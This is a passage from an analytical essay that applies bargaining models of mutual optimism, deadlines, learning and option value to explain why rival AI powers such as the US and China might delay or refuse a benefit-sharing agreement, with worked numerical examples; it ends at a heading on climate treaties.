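If rivals start from different priors, they can disagree even after sharing all their secrets. Yildiz (2004), in *Waiting to Persuade*, stresses that rationality and a common prior are separate assumptions. Rationality requires a party to revise its beliefs consistently and act on them, but it doesn't determine what the party believed at the start. He notes that most critics of the common prior take a rationalist approach, including Morris (1995), Savage, Kreps and Gul. The defences he lists are that the assumption simplifies analysis, is widely used by economists and lets them study the effects of information alone. These are good reasons to build a model with a common prior, but they give little reason to think that real rivals have one.

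A better defence is based on learning. Blackwell and Dubins showed in 1962 that, under certain conditions, people who observe the same long series of events come to make nearly the same predictions. Two governments that have watched the same technology develop for decades might therefore be expected to agree. Yildiz replies that this result requires endless repeated trials, signals with a limited number of possible values, and common knowledge of how the signals relate to the truth. Real negotiations meet none of these conditions. With Acemoglu and Chernozhukov, he also found that the result is fragile, because wherever it applies, there are slightly different starting beliefs from which the views of two observers of the same evidence will almost surely diverge.

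The difficulty is greatest for events that happen only once, because deciding which past cases are similar is a matter of judgment. As Yildiz points out, two litigants may both know how often a judge sides with defendants and still disagree about their own case, because the plaintiff thinks it is unlike the others.

Nobody has a record of earlier races for a decisive lead in AI, so the US and China could share every test result and still rationally disagree about whether computing power, research talent or rapid adoption will matter most. One might treat nuclear weapons as the closest precedent, and the other might choose electricity, which spread across many countries.

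Aumann accepted that his theorem might be evidence against the common prior, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree about probabilities. Yildiz makes a similar point about Milgrom and Stokey's result, noting that traders keep betting against each other after receiving new information.

Still, different priors explain refusals almost too easily, since a theorist can choose whatever priors produce the behaviour. Fey and Ramsay object that the approach does not explain where the differences come from. Yildiz grants that one can question a belief that seems to contradict overwhelming evidence. The case against assuming a common prior is strong for something as new as an AI race, but it does not justify every confident forecast. A government that relies on this case should be able to say which precedent or assumption it weighs differently from its rival.

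### Does mutual optimism cause war?

Political scientists have debated the same question about war. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two states disagree about their relative strength, because each then demands more than the other will concede. Fearon (1995) asked how this could happen between rational states, since war is destructive and some peaceful division would leave both better off. He pointed to states' private information and their incentive to misrepresent it. A strong state cannot prove its strength by claiming it, because a weak state would make the same claim.

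Fey and Ramsay then set out to show that mutual optimism cannot be the cause. In their 2007 model, war occurs only if both states stand firm, and either can choose a settlement instead. The terms of the settlement may depend on the true balance of power but not on which state asks for it. If the states share a prior and war is a public event, no equilibrium includes a war. (In an equilibrium, no party can do better by changing its own strategy.)

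The proof resembles Aumann's. Consider all the situations in which the states would fight. Across these situations, each must expect its chance of victory to be at least as large, on average, as its share in a settlement plus its costs of war. Add the two conditions together. The chances of victory sum to 1 and so do the settlement shares, which gives

1 ≥ 1 + the total costs of war.

If war costs anything, two rational states cannot both expect to win a war that they both know is about to start. If they have a hotline, at least one of them should prefer to call and settle. Fey and Ramsay show that this result holds even if leaders sometimes ignore unwelcome information.

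In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), Slantchev and Tarar objected that this model lets one state impose peace on another. In their example, each state has even odds of winning and would lose a quarter of the prize by fighting, so each expects 25% from a war. The settlement gives one state 80% and the other 20%. The second state would rather fight, but the first can always impose the settlement. Peace therefore follows from the model's rules, whatever the states believe.

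Slantchev and Tarar propose a different model, in which one state makes a single offer and the other either accepts it or goes to war. Suppose the second state has a 75% chance of winning if it is strong and a 25% chance if it is weak, only it knows which it is, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the prize by fighting. The second state will accept no less than 65% of the prize if strong, and no less than 15% if weak. The first state can guarantee peace by offering 65%, but it does better on average by offering 15% and risking war if it puts the chance of a strong opponent below about 71%. They call the first state optimistic when its estimate is below this threshold. War breaks out exactly when the first state is optimistic and the second is strong.

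Fey and Ramsay (2011) replied in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* that this definition concerns the first state's hope that its offer will succeed, when it should concern its hope of winning the war. They added that optimism can be mutual only if both sides have private information.

The numbers above support part of the complaint. If the first state thinks there is a 70% chance that its opponent is strong, it gives itself only a 40% chance of victory. After costs, it expects 30% of the prize from a war, and a strong opponent expects 65%. Those add up to 95%, so there is a division that both prefer to war. The first state still gambles on the low offer, because it is worth slightly more on average (36%) than the safe one (35%), and war follows if the opponent is strong. But if the first state thinks a strong opponent is only 50% likely, it expects 40% from a war. The two expectations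 then total 105%, and no division can satisfy both. Only some of the wars in the ultimatum model therefore come from mutual optimism.

Fey and Ramsay also argue that a state whose offer is refused would recognise that its opponent is strong and want to offer more, so only one side is still optimistic on the eve of war. Slantchev and Tarar reply that this is true only if the opponent has two possible levels of strength. With three, refusing the lowest offer rules out only the weakest opponent, and the first state may still prefer to make another risky offer.

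### When one refusal is enough

A benefit-sharing agreement requires every party to sign, and the race for advanced AI continues if any of them refuses. The 2007 theorem instead assumes that either side can insist on a settlement. The model in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay, 2019) is a closer match because either state can start a war and peace requires both to accept the settlement.

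In this setting, a party's signature makes a difference only if its rival signs too, so the party should consider what it can infer from the rival's willingness to sign. Suppose the two laboratories must decide once, simultaneously, whether to accept an even split. If only weak laboratories sign, a strong one knows that its signature matters only against a weak rival, which it would certainly beat, so it refuses. The laboratories then race in three of the four possible pairings, but both are strong, and therefore optimistic, in only one of those three.

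Fey and Ramsay prove the general version of this result. When either side can start a war, any equilibrium in which war occurs includes some wars without mutual optimism. They also show that lasting peace is impossible in such a model if either side may sometimes expect more from war than from the settlement. In their 2011 reply, they compare this to an office that two students share. Finding both there with the light on does not show that it takes two people to switch it on. *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War* (Fey and Ramsay 2016) reaches a similar conclusion when the states bargain over the terms, and calls mutual optimism at best a partial explanation.

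A party may also refuse because it expects other strong parties to refuse. Suppose racing would cost each laboratory 30% of the prize. A strong laboratory that knows only its own strength expects 75% minus 30%, or 45%, from the race. The agreement offers 50%, so the laboratory will sign if it expects every kind of rival to sign. If it expects only weak rivals to sign, it compares the 50% with the 70% it would get by racing a weak laboratory, and refuses. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling. In a similar example from Fey and Ramsay, with three equally likely types on each side, war breaks out in eight of the nine pairings, although no type of either state is optimistic.

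The parties to a benefit-sharing agreement have an advantage over the states in this model because they can negotiate again after a refusal for as long as the early window lasts. If two strong laboratories both sincerely refuse on Monday, each learns that the other is strong and puts its own chance at 50%, so they could sign on Tuesday. If one is strong and the other weak, they learn that from Monday's answers too, and the strong one will insist on nearly everything. Mutual optimism between rational parties with a common prior should therefore fade if they make concrete offers and their refusals are informative. Bluffing and unrelated reasons for refusing can prevent this. Even if optimism fades, one party that considers the terms too low can still block a deal.

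### Three sources of mutual optimism

Two strong laboratories that each estimate a 75% chance of winning are both fully rational. Each has drawn the correct conclusion from what it knows, and over many races its estimates would match how often it won. If they could see each other's results, both would lower their estimates to 50%.

Parties with different priors are rational in the narrower sense that each is consistent, updates correctly and pursues its own interests given its beliefs. But if they ran the same race many times, at most one of their estimates could match the results.

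Biased judgment is not even consistent, because the party misreads its own evidence. If weak laboratories ignore their bad test results and still think they are as likely to be strong as weak, they will put their chance of winning at 50% instead of 25%, and the average y over the four pairings will rise from zero to 0.25. Refusing a low offer may still be sensible given that belief, but the belief itself is mistaken.

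Bias can also stop a party from learning from the other's refusal. Yildiz reports that people recognise self-serving bias in others but not in themselves. If China attributes an American refusal to American overconfidence, it has no reason to think the US is stronger than it had assumed. The US can dismiss a Chinese refusal in the same way.

An observer may be unable to tell from a party's behaviour in a negotiation whether it is biased or started from a different prior. Fey and Ramsay prove that for any game between rational players with different priors, there is an equivalent game in which the players share a prior but process information imperfectly. Private information is easier to rule out as the cause of a disagreement. If two laboratories open their records to each other and both still claim a 70% chance of winning, they are not disagreeing because of secrets.

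## When optimism delays agreement over time

In the one-shot model, where a refusal leads straight to the race, enough mutual optimism rules out a deal. But in most negotiations the sides meet again after a refusal, so each compares today's offer with the terms it expects later. Optimism delays agreement only if it makes those later terms look better than a deal now.

### Bargaining over many rounds

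In *Bargaining Without a Common Prior*, Yildiz models this question with repeated offers. Two risk-neutral parties want to divide one unit. At each date, chance determines which of them proposes a division. The negotiation ends if the other accepts; otherwise they move to the next date, when the same gains are worth less. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit received one period later. If δ is 0.99 and a period is a month, each month of delay reduces the value of the gains by 1%. The parties may disagree about who is likely to propose, and y is again the amount by which the sum of their two probabilities exceeds one. Each knows the other's beliefs, so neither learns anything from a refusal.

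The right to propose is valuable because the other side can only accept or wait, and waiting makes a deal worth less. Suppose the benefits total 1 and each party thinks waiting is worth 0.45 to it today. The proposer can offer 0.45 and keep 0.55, which is 0.10 more than it expects from waiting. A party's payoff in the model is the discounted sum of all the extras it expects to collect as proposer. Yildiz therefore treats the chance of proposing as a stand-in for bargaining power, meaning whatever lets a party set the terms at a given moment. In a conflict with a mediator, for instance, power lies with the side whose wishes the mediator's next proposal will reflect. In talks about AI, it might lie with the country that has just released the most capable model.

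The parties disagree when their expectations from waiting add up to more than there is to divide. If S is the sum of what the two expect at the next date, they disagree today when

δ × S > 1.

Suppose there are only two dates, δ is 0.9, and each party is certain that it will make the last offer. At the second date, the responder will accept anything because otherwise it gets nothing, so the proposer takes the whole unit. At the first date, each party expects to get that full unit at the second, which is worth 0.9 today. Satisfying both would take 1.8 units and there is only one to divide, so they wait, and one of them turns out to be wrong. Optimism about making the last offer delays agreement here, just as optimism about the verdict can delay the settlement of a lawsuit.

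### Why lasting optimism leads to agreement

With more dates, the result can reverse. Suppose there are four dates, δ is 0.7, and each party is certain that it will make every remaining offer. On the last date, the proposer again takes everything. One date earlier, each expects 0.7 from waiting, so they disagree.

One date earlier, both know that a refusal will delay agreement by two periods, so waiting is worth only 0.49 to each. These demands add up to 0.98, so a deal is just possible. The proposer gives the other side 0.49 and keeps 0.51, which makes proposing worth only 0.02 more than responding. At the first date, each party is still certain that it will propose next, but it expects to get only 0.51, which is worth about 0.36 today. Both can have that much, so they sign at once.

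Yildiz's immediate agreement theorem (2003) makes this general. If both parties know that they will remain optimistic for long enough, they agree at the first date, however optimistic they are. The proof uses the sum of their expectations at a date when they would agree:

S(t) = 1 + y(t) × [1 - δ × S(t+1)].

The term in square brackets is the proposer's extra gain. If S(t+1) lies between 1 and 1/δ, this gain is at most 1 - δ. Since y cannot exceed 1 with two parties, S(t) is at most 2 - δ, which is below 1/δ. The parties would therefore also agree one date earlier, and repeating the argument shows that they would agree at every earlier date, including the first. With δ at 0.99, two parties that are each certain of being the proposer next month overclaim by at most 1%, which is slightly too little to make up for a month's delay.

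Each side knows that its rival will be just as stubborn next month. A stubborn rival accepts only an offer close to what it hopes to get by waiting, so even the party with the stronger bargaining position can't gain much from it.

How long optimism must last to guarantee an immediate deal depends on how quickly delay reduces the deal's value. If the value falls by 1% a month, two parties may wait for a final date at most 68 months away, so optimism that will last about 70 months is enough. The early period of an AI race could easily be shorter than that.

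The theorem also assumes that the parties don't revise their beliefs as they negotiate, and that neither can get its share without the other's consent. Both assumptions are doubtful in an AI race.

### Deadlines and events that fix power

A deadline restores the two-date result. Suppose each party gives itself a 70% chance of having the upper hand in any month, and the talks must end on a known date. In the final month, the party with the upper hand can take everything, so the parties' expected shares add up to 1.4 units. If delay shrinks the gains by 1% a month, those shares are together worth more than one unit today as long as the deadline is no more than 33 months away. If it is two years away, the parties will wait until the last month and lose 21% of the gains. If it is three years away, they would lose too much by waiting, so they sign immediately.

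Yildiz points out that such a delay is wasteful even by the parties' own beliefs, unlike disagreement in the one-shot model. In the two-year example, each party expects to get 0.7 units in the final month, worth about 0.55 today. They could instead agree that whoever has the upper hand next month takes everything, which each would value at 0.69. Both would prefer this bet, but in the model they can sign only fixed divisions.

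Negotiators often settle at the last minute. In 2011, Democratic and Republican leaders agreed to raise the US debt ceiling on 31 July, three days before the Treasury might have defaulted. Simsek and Yildiz (2016), in *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, argue that waiting for a deadline is one case of a wider pattern, in which optimistic parties wait until bargaining power becomes durable, meaning that it will no longer change much.

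In their example, Ann and Bob are dividing a dollar, and their bargaining power will become permanently fixed on a known date. They will settle then, because each can expect a share equal to their power. Before that date, each expects to end up with three quarters of the power. If a dollar on that date is worth more than 67 cents today, each expects more than 50 cents from waiting, so they cannot agree. If the dollar loses 1% of its value each month, they would wait up to 40 months.

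Elections can have the same effect. Simsek and Yildiz cite a finding by Mayhew that US Congresses between 1947 and 1990 passed 25% fewer important laws in the two years before a presidential election than in the two years after one. House Republicans were reluctant to negotiate over tax cuts in late 1999, when they hoped to regain the presidency, and passed large cuts in 2001 once they had. This fits the theory, but Simsek and Yildiz acknowledge that a party might also refuse a deal before an election because the deal would help its opponents win votes. They also predict more delay before elections in which the president cannot run again. The data show this pattern, but the sample is too small for the result to be statistically significant.

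An AI race may follow the same course. As long as each new model can change who is ahead, both sides can hope to lead later. If a lead then starts to reinforce itself, for example because the leader's systems speed up its own research, power becomes durable. Optimists would want to wait until they know who leads when that happens before dividing the gains.

The terms would also depend on timing. In the Simsek and Yildiz model, the side that has just won an election gets terms that reflect nearly its full strength. As the next election approaches, it has to concede more because the weaker side can credibly threaten to wait.

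Nobody knows when an AI race will end, and uncertainty about a deadline can remove the reason to wait for it. Yildiz (2004), in *Optimism, Deadline Effect, and Stochastic Deadlines*, shows that parties agree almost at once if the deadline is random, they can make offers very often, and power shifts quickly. A party that waits for the last minute may miss it, and no single earlier moment offers enough to be worth waiting for. He suggests that mediators could therefore tie a deadline to a random event outside the parties' control.

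Making the deadline uncertain reduces delay if bargaining power shifts many times during the period when the deadline might fall. But computing capacity and research talent change slowly, so a country that is ahead this month will probably be ahead next month. Simsek and Yildiz show that when bargaining power is durable, the deadline effect can persist even if the date is uncertain, though it weakens as the uncertainty grows.

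### Three or more parties

The immediate agreement theorem can fail when more than two parties must consent. *Waiting to settle* (Ali 2006) gives an example with three parties, five dates and a δ of 0.57, in which each party is certain that it will make every offer.

On the last date the proposer takes everything, and one date earlier the parties disagree. On the middle date, each party will accept 0.325 of the gains, so the proposer gives the other two that share each and keeps 0.35. One date before that, each party expects only 0.57 × 0.35, or 0.20, from waiting, so the proposer can give the other two 0.40 in total and keep 0.60. Because the proposer's share is now larger, each party expects 0.34 from waiting at the first date. Together the three would need 1.03, which is more than the total available, so they fail to agree. They settle one period later and lose 43% of the gains.

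This can't happen with two parties because their combined optimism can't exceed one. With three or more it can, and Ali shows that delay becomes possible when δ × y is greater than one. Low expectations in one period then leave the proposer so much that expectations in the previous period are too high for a deal, so the negotiation alternates between periods when a deal is possible and periods when it isn't.

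This takes a great deal of optimism. Five AI companies that each give themselves a 30% chance of having the upper hand have a y of 0.5 and would sign at once. At a δ of 0.99, their average would have to exceed 40%. The delay is also short if the parties meet often. By Ali's formula, even five companies that are each certain of always having the upper hand would lose at most three months if they could make an offer every month at a cost of 1%. If they met only once a year, they might take up to three years and lose 30% of the gains. A large number of signatories is therefore a weak explanation for long delays unless serious offers are rare. (The explanation concerns optimism only; a party that holds out for better terms is a separate problem.)

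Ortner (2012), in *Optimism, Delay and (In)Efficiency in a Stochastic Model of Bargaining*, finds that when gains may grow, optimistic parties may also pass up a deal they should take now, because each expects a stronger bargaining position once there is more to divide. This inefficiency also disappears as offers become more frequent. Growth is a poor reason to delay a benefit-sharing agreement in any case, since the parties can decide today how to divide later gains.

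### Waiting to persuade

So far, the parties' beliefs have stayed fixed. In *Waiting to Persuade* (2004), Yildiz lets them learn. A party that believes it is strong must also believe that events will probably show it to be strong. It therefore expects its rival to see those events, lower its expectations and accept worse terms, while the rival expects events to persuade the first party instead. If the rival learns quickly, the first party expects to gain more by waiting than it loses from the delay.

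In the model, each party forms its expectations by counting how often each side has had the upper hand. Party A starts as if it had already watched n rounds and had held the upper hand in a certain number of them. Party B starts with the same n but a different count of the rounds in which A had the upper hand. Suppose n is 10, A credits itself with 8 rounds, and B credits A with only 3. A then gives itself an 80% chance of having the upper hand in any future month, and B gives itself 70%. The two counts differ by 5, so y starts at 5/10, or 0.5.

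Both add what actually happens to their counts. If A has the upper hand in the first month, B's estimate for A rises from 3/10 to 4/11, or 36%. After t months, whatever has happened,

y(t) = difference / (t + n).

Each side expects the next 10 months to move the other's estimate 25 percentage points toward its own, while its own stays the same. A expects to have the upper hand in 8 of those months, which would raise B's estimate of A's chances from 30% to 11/20, or 55%. B expects A to have it in only 3, which would lower A's estimate from 80% to 55%. Because each already knows the other's estimate, they can hold these expectations only if they have different priors.

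Yildiz proves that the parties always agree on a fixed date, which both know from the start, and never before it. They cannot sign earlier because the terms will depend on who has the upper hand in the meantime, and each expects to do well. Delay is therefore certain, whereas if each party were merely slow to reveal what it knows, some would settle immediately.

The date depends on how fast optimism falls. In one month, y falls by

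difference / [(t + n)(t + n + 1)].

This fall is large at first and shrinks as the parties accumulate experience. Yildiz's later review corrects an algebraic mistake in the 2004 paper's bounds. Under the corrected bounds, the parties disagree at least until the monthly fall has shrunk to 2(1 - δ)/δ, and they agree by the time it has shrunk to (1 - δ)/δ. Below that level, a month's delay destroys more value than either side can hope to gain from the other's learning.

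With δ at 0.99, these two levels are 0.0202 and 0.0101. In the example, y falls by 0.045 in the first month. The monthly fall shrinks to 0.0202 at about month 5 and to 0.0101 at about month 12. The parties therefore settle between those dates, after losing between 5% and 11% of the gains.

The parties are still far from agreeing about their prospects when they sign at month 12, with y at 0.23. Yildiz calls optimism negligible once y is below (1 - δ)/δ, because it then cannot cause delay under any pattern of beliefs. y does not fall that low until month 485, some forty years after the parties sign. They sign earlier because they have given up hope of changing each other's minds.

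This is clearer when beliefs are firmer. Suppose n is 100, A credits itself with 80 rounds and B credits A with 30. Their percentages are the same as before and y is still 0.5, but a month in which A has the upper hand now moves B's estimate only from 30% to 30.7%. The first month's fall in y is 0.005, already below the lower level, so the parties sign immediately. Each accepts a share roughly in proportion to its own estimate, about 53% for A and 47% for B. A still believes that it will have the upper hand 80% of the time, but it knows that persuading B would take too long to be worth the delay.

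The table applies the same calculation to other degrees of firmness, with y starting at 0.5 and δ at 0.99. In this model, n is also the number of months optimism takes to halve.

| Firmness of beliefs (n) | When the parties agree | When optimism becomes negligible |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Between about month 6 and month 11 | Month 291 |
| 10 | Between about month 5 and month 12 | Month 485 |
| 20 | Between about month 2 and month 11 | Month 970 |
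| 100 | Immediately | Month 4,850 |

The parties sign at once if their optimism will take more than about four years to halve, and they wait only weeks if evidence will settle the matter within weeks. They wait longest when the matter looks likely to be settled in about a year. When offers are frequent, the largest loss from such a delay over all possible beliefs is between about 12% and 22% of the gains according to the corrected bounds, compared with Yildiz's figure of 17%.

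### What AI rivals could learn by waiting

AI companies release new models several times a year, and anyone can compare the published test results. This seems like the kind of evidence that encourages optimists to wait. If American officials expect the next generation of models to show that China cannot keep up, they have a reason to postpone talks until its release, and so do Chinese officials who expect it to show that the gap is closing.

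But test results show only who has the better model today. If the parties disagree about what will decide the race, a year of results may change their beliefs about who is ahead without much changing their beliefs about who will win. In Yildiz's model, only learning about future power gives the parties a reason to wait, so governments would have no reason to wait for the next release if they understood that it would persuade nobody.

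Yildiz notes that a single decisive event can also cause this kind of delay if uncertainty about it resolves gradually. If the news comes all at once, the parties may wait for it. *Pretrial negotiations under optimism* (Vasserman and Yildiz, 2019) studies litigants who expect that public information about their case may arrive before the trial. They settle as soon as it arrives. Without it, they may settle immediately, on a particular later date, or never, depending on how optimistic they are.

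The parties can also learn from the absence of news. Yildiz describes a model by Thanassoulis in which a seller thinks a second buyer will probably turn up and the first buyer doubts it. Each day without a second buyer lowers both parties' estimates that one exists, though a nearly certain seller's estimate falls much more slowly than an uncertain one's. Suppose the buyer would get half the gains in a deal, each month of delay reduces the deal's value by 1%, and a second buyer, if one exists, has a 10% chance of appearing each month. The two then delay agreement as long as their estimates differ by more than 20 percentage points. Similarly, a government that expects a sudden breakthrough at home should become less confident with each month that passes without one, and its rival may wait for that to happen.

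How long the parties delay depends heavily on how much they lose by waiting a month. In Yildiz's model, they receive nothing until they sign. The gains from AI will arrive at the same time whether the parties sign in January or in December, so by waiting they lose only what racing without an agreement destroys. That could be much less than 1% of the gains a month. With loose beliefs (n = 10) and a loss of 0.1% a month, the settlement date moves from between months 5 and 12 to between about months 40 and 60. Such a delay would waste only 4% to 6% of the gains, if the parties can still sign at the end of it.

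### When a decisive lead makes consent unnecessary

Rivals in an AI race who put off a deal until they have more evidence about who is ahead may be unable to reach one later. Litigants who wait for evidence still need each other's consent to settle once it arrives. In an AI race, if the evidence shows that one side has a decisive lead, that side no longer needs the other's consent, and the deal is lost.

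Yildiz notes that his immediate agreement theorem can fail when parties are able to leave the talks and take a share without the other's consent. Suppose each party is sure that next period it will be able to leave with a share B, while the other gets nothing. Neither will accept less than δ × B today, so no division works if 2 × δ × B is greater than one. With δ at 0.99, any B above about 50.5% prevents agreement. A longer negotiation doesn't help. In the theorem, lasting optimism leads to agreement because a stubborn rival limits what the other side can get, but a rival's stubbornness doesn't limit a party that expects to take its share without consent. The delay persists only if both sides expect this. In Yildiz's example where only one does, a negotiation that could run for a long time ends immediately, either in a deal or with that party leaving to take its share.

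The example can be extended to a race in which nobody knows when a lead will emerge. Let h be the chance in any month that one side gains a decisive lead and takes everything, and let y now measure the parties' mutual optimism about who that will be. If no lead emerges, their expectations from further talks add up to at least one. Their expectations from waiting a month are therefore worth at least

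δ × [h(1 + y) + (1 - h)] = δ(1 + hy).

This exceeds one, so the parties refuse every fixed split, when

h × y > (1 - δ)/δ.

With δ at 0.99 and y at 0.5, a monthly chance above about 2% that one party gains a decisive lead is enough to delay agreement. A danger that would destroy the gains encourages earlier agreement because it adds to the expected loss from waiting. The prospect of a decisive lead doesn't add to that loss for risk-neutral parties, and each sees it as a bet on favourable terms.

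Firm beliefs led to immediate agreement in the persuasion model, but here they are more dangerous than loose ones. Suppose the monthly chance of a decisive lead is 3%. The parties refuse every split until y falls below about 0.34. With loose beliefs (n = 10), this takes five months, and there is a 14% chance that the race ends first. With firm beliefs (n = 100), it takes about four years, and that chance rises to 77%.

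A leader that waits to persuade a rival can succeed only if the evidence becomes strong enough to change the rival's mind while the leader still needs its consent. A lead of several months that competitors can close would satisfy both conditions. A lead that grows by itself might go from unconvincing to decisive before the parties could meet to negotiate.

These figures are for risk-neutral parties, so they describe companies better than governments that fear ruin. A shared fear of disaster would raise the threshold, which is the monthly chance of a decisive lead needed to block a deal. If both sides believe that each month of racing carries a 1% risk of destroying everything, and that signing would remove that risk, the threshold at y = 0.5 rises from about 2% to about 4%.

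## The option value of waiting to learn more

A party may also delay because it is unsure of its own judgement. It thinks events could change its decision, and it wants to find out whether they do before it binds itself. This differs from waiting to persuade, where a party expects events to change its rival's opinion but not its own. Even two parties that agree about everything, including the odds of winning the race, can have reason to wait and learn.

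A government with rational beliefs can't expect next year's news to make a treaty look better on average. The news is useful because the government can act on it, signing if the news favors the treaty and refusing if it doesn't.

### What the option is worth

The option value of waiting is the gain from postponing a hard-to-reverse choice until information that could change it arrives. Arrow and Fisher, and independently Henry, described it in 1974 for decisions such as whether to develop a wild area. A developer who waits can still build next year, but nobody can restore the area once it is built on. Dixit and Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) summarises their result as showing that waiting becomes more valuable as the losses from mistakes grow.

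Waiting has option value only if the choice is hard to reverse, information will come, and that information could change the choice. Suppose a government thinks a proposed treaty is 70% likely to prove enforceable. An enforceable treaty would gain it 40 compared with no treaty. An unenforceable one would cost it 60, because it would keep its promises while its rival cheated. Signing now is worth

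0.7 × 40 - 0.3 × 60 = 10.

If the government waits until it knows, it will sign only if the treaty is enforceable. That is worth 0.7 × 40 = 28 on average, provided the early window is still open. If c is the chance that the window closes first, waiting is better when

28 × (1 - c) > 10,

which is true for any c below about 64%. The table shows how this limit moves when one feature of the example changes.

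| Change to the example | Value of signing now | Value of waiting if the window stays open | Waiting is better if the chance of closure is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 28 | 64% |
| The answer has only an even chance of arriving | 10 | 19 | 47% |
| The treaty is 95% likely to be enforceable | 35 | 38 | 8% |
| Leaving a failed treaty costs 5 instead of 60 | 26.5 | 28 | 5% |
| Even an unenforceable treaty gains the government 10 | 31 | 31 | 0% |

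In the last row, the government would sign no matter what it learned, so it gains nothing by waiting. The row above shows how much reversibility matters. If the government can leave a failed treaty with little loss, it should sign now unless it is almost sure that it will still have the chance later.

A government rarely knows when the answer will arrive or when the window will close. Suppose either could happen in any month, and the answer takes a year on average. In the original example, waiting is better if the window lasts at least about seven months on average. So a government can be right to wait even though the window will probably close before it has its answer. If many governments reasoned this way, most of them could lose treaties that would have worked.

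The calculation also assumes that a party can learn what it needs to know just by waiting. But putting off inspections won't show whether inspectors can track AI chips in two rival countries. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* warns that ways of monitoring and enforcing an early deal would be relatively untested. They will be just as untested in two years if nobody tries them, so doubts about enforcement are often a better argument for a small trial agreement than for delay.

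The option to wait also changes what a party will accept. Singh (1996), in *Nash Bargaining with the Option to Wait*, shows that the chance to postpone bargaining determines each side's disagreement payoff in today's talks. If the window has an even chance of closing, waiting is worth 14 to the government in the example, so it will sign today only if someone makes the treaty worth at least 4 more to it, which a rival in a hurry might offer to do.

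### What a party might learn

Learning whether terms can be enforced may help both sides, since neither wants to honour an agreement that the other is breaking, but learning who will win can help one side at the other's expense. In the earlier example, two powers with even odds and logarithmic utility race for 10,000 units. If one of them could secretly learn the result while an offer of an even split stayed open, it would refuse the offer if it was going to win and accept if it was going to lose. It would value that position as highly as a guaranteed 7,071 units, compared with the 5,000 it would get by signing now.

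Its rival would like to do the same. But once both know the result, the winner will refuse every split and the loser will have nothing to offer. So before the news arrives, waiting for it is worth no more to either power than racing without an agreement. This is the limiting case of the shrinking surplus. The information is valuable to one power if it alone has it, but once both have it, they can no longer insure each other against losing, which was their reason to sign.

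Two powers can agree on percentages without knowing how large the gains will be, but learning the total first could help them avoid paying for an expensive inspection system that the gains wouldn't justify. However, some deals are possible only while the total is unknown. In an example from *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, Annie and Bob will each receive either 100 units or 10, with equal chance. Annie is risk-neutral and Bob has logarithmic utility, so he agrees to pay her 30 units if the total is large and she agrees to pay him 8 if it is small. Her average rises from 55 to 66 units, and the guaranteed amount that Bob would value as much as his uncertain payoff rises from 31.6 to 35.5. Once they know the total, they can no longer make this deal, because one of them would only be giving resources away.

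A party may also learn what it values. A government might trade away its claim to resources in space because it sees no use for them, and after years of reflection wish it had kept them. Waiting could prevent that mistake, but it could also rule out trades that people with different moral concerns can make only while they are uncertain. The same paper imagines that Ava cares a hundred times more about resources if a certain moral theory is true, which has a 10% chance, while Ben values them equally either way. Each starts with 50 units whether or not the theory is true. Ben agrees to give Ava all 50 of his units if the theory is true, in return for 6 of hers if it is false. He gains slightly on average, and by her own measure Ava nearly doubles her expected impact.

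Information tends to improve an agreement when it is good or bad news for every party, such as whether inspections work, but it tends to prevent an agreement when it reveals which parties will have to pay.

### When waiting makes the total larger

Delay can be efficient when the amount to be divided changes over time. *A Stochastic Model of Sequential Bargaining with Complete Information* (Merlo and Wilson, 1995) studies parties who must agree unanimously on how to divide a "cake" whose size varies unpredictably. *Identification and Estimation of Stochastic Bargaining Models* (Merlo and Tang, 2011) gives the example of investors deciding when to sell a portfolio they own together and how to share the proceeds. If the parties are equally patient and risk-neutral, they agree as soon as today's cake is at least as large as the discounted value they expect from waiting.

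Suppose the portfolio is worth 60 today and will be worth either 100 or 40 next month, with equal chance. If the discount factor is 0.99, waiting is worth at least 0.99 × 70 = 69.3, so the investors wait. They may regret it if the price falls, but each can expect to get more than from a sale today. Merlo and Wilson show in *Efficient delays in a stochastic model of bargaining* (1997) that the parties choose the same moment that a single owner would. Whoever makes the offer gets a larger share, but this doesn't affect when they agree.

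Optimism can make such a delay longer than is efficient. In an example from Ortner, the cake is small now but will eventually grow to 1, and each of two parties is certain that it will make every future offer. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the cake has a 50% chance of growing each period, a single owner would accept any cake above 0.82 immediately. The two optimists would refuse any cake below 0.86. Most of their waiting would be sensible, and only the refusal of cakes between 0.82 and 0.86 would be wasteful.

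In these models, the parties divide only the gains available when they sign. A benefit-sharing agreement also covers later gains, so growth justifies delay only if signing itself limits the total. An agreement that also froze AI development would limit it, so both powers might prefer to wait for more capable systems before signing if they thought they could build them safely.

Fixed payments create a different problem, which *Option Values and Bargaining Delays* (Avery and Zemsky, 1994) analyses. Both sides in its model know what an asset is worth today, but its value may change before the recipient has to answer an offer, so the offer gives the recipient an option. Suppose two partners each own half of an asset worth 100, and one offers to buy the other's half for 50. Next month the asset is equally likely to be worth 120 or 80. If it rises, the other partner will refuse and keep a half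 worth 60. If it falls, she will take the 50 instead of keeping a half worth 40. On average she gets 55, and the extra 5 comes from the partner who made the offer.

Avery and Zemsky find that patient bargainers make cautious offers, which the other side rejects if the asset rises in value. Their model also has equilibria in which the players wait many periods before making a serious offer. In a limiting case, the delay can be arbitrarily long and the payoffs arbitrarily small, even though neither side has private information. Powers negotiating over AI could reduce this problem by offering percentages. A recipient offered half the asset gains nothing by waiting to learn its value, because the share is the same whether the asset is worth 80 or 120. But if news about who is winning can arrive before the reply, even an offer of half the gains gives the recipient a valuable option.

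Delay can also be inefficient if the parties' payoffs without a deal keep changing. *Bargaining with stochastic disagreement payoffs* (2002) finds this in a model where the side due to make an offer can hold it back without losing its turn. Changes in an AI race affect each power's prospects without a deal as well as the total gains, so changing circumstances alone don't make a delay efficient.

### Evidence from models of climate treaties

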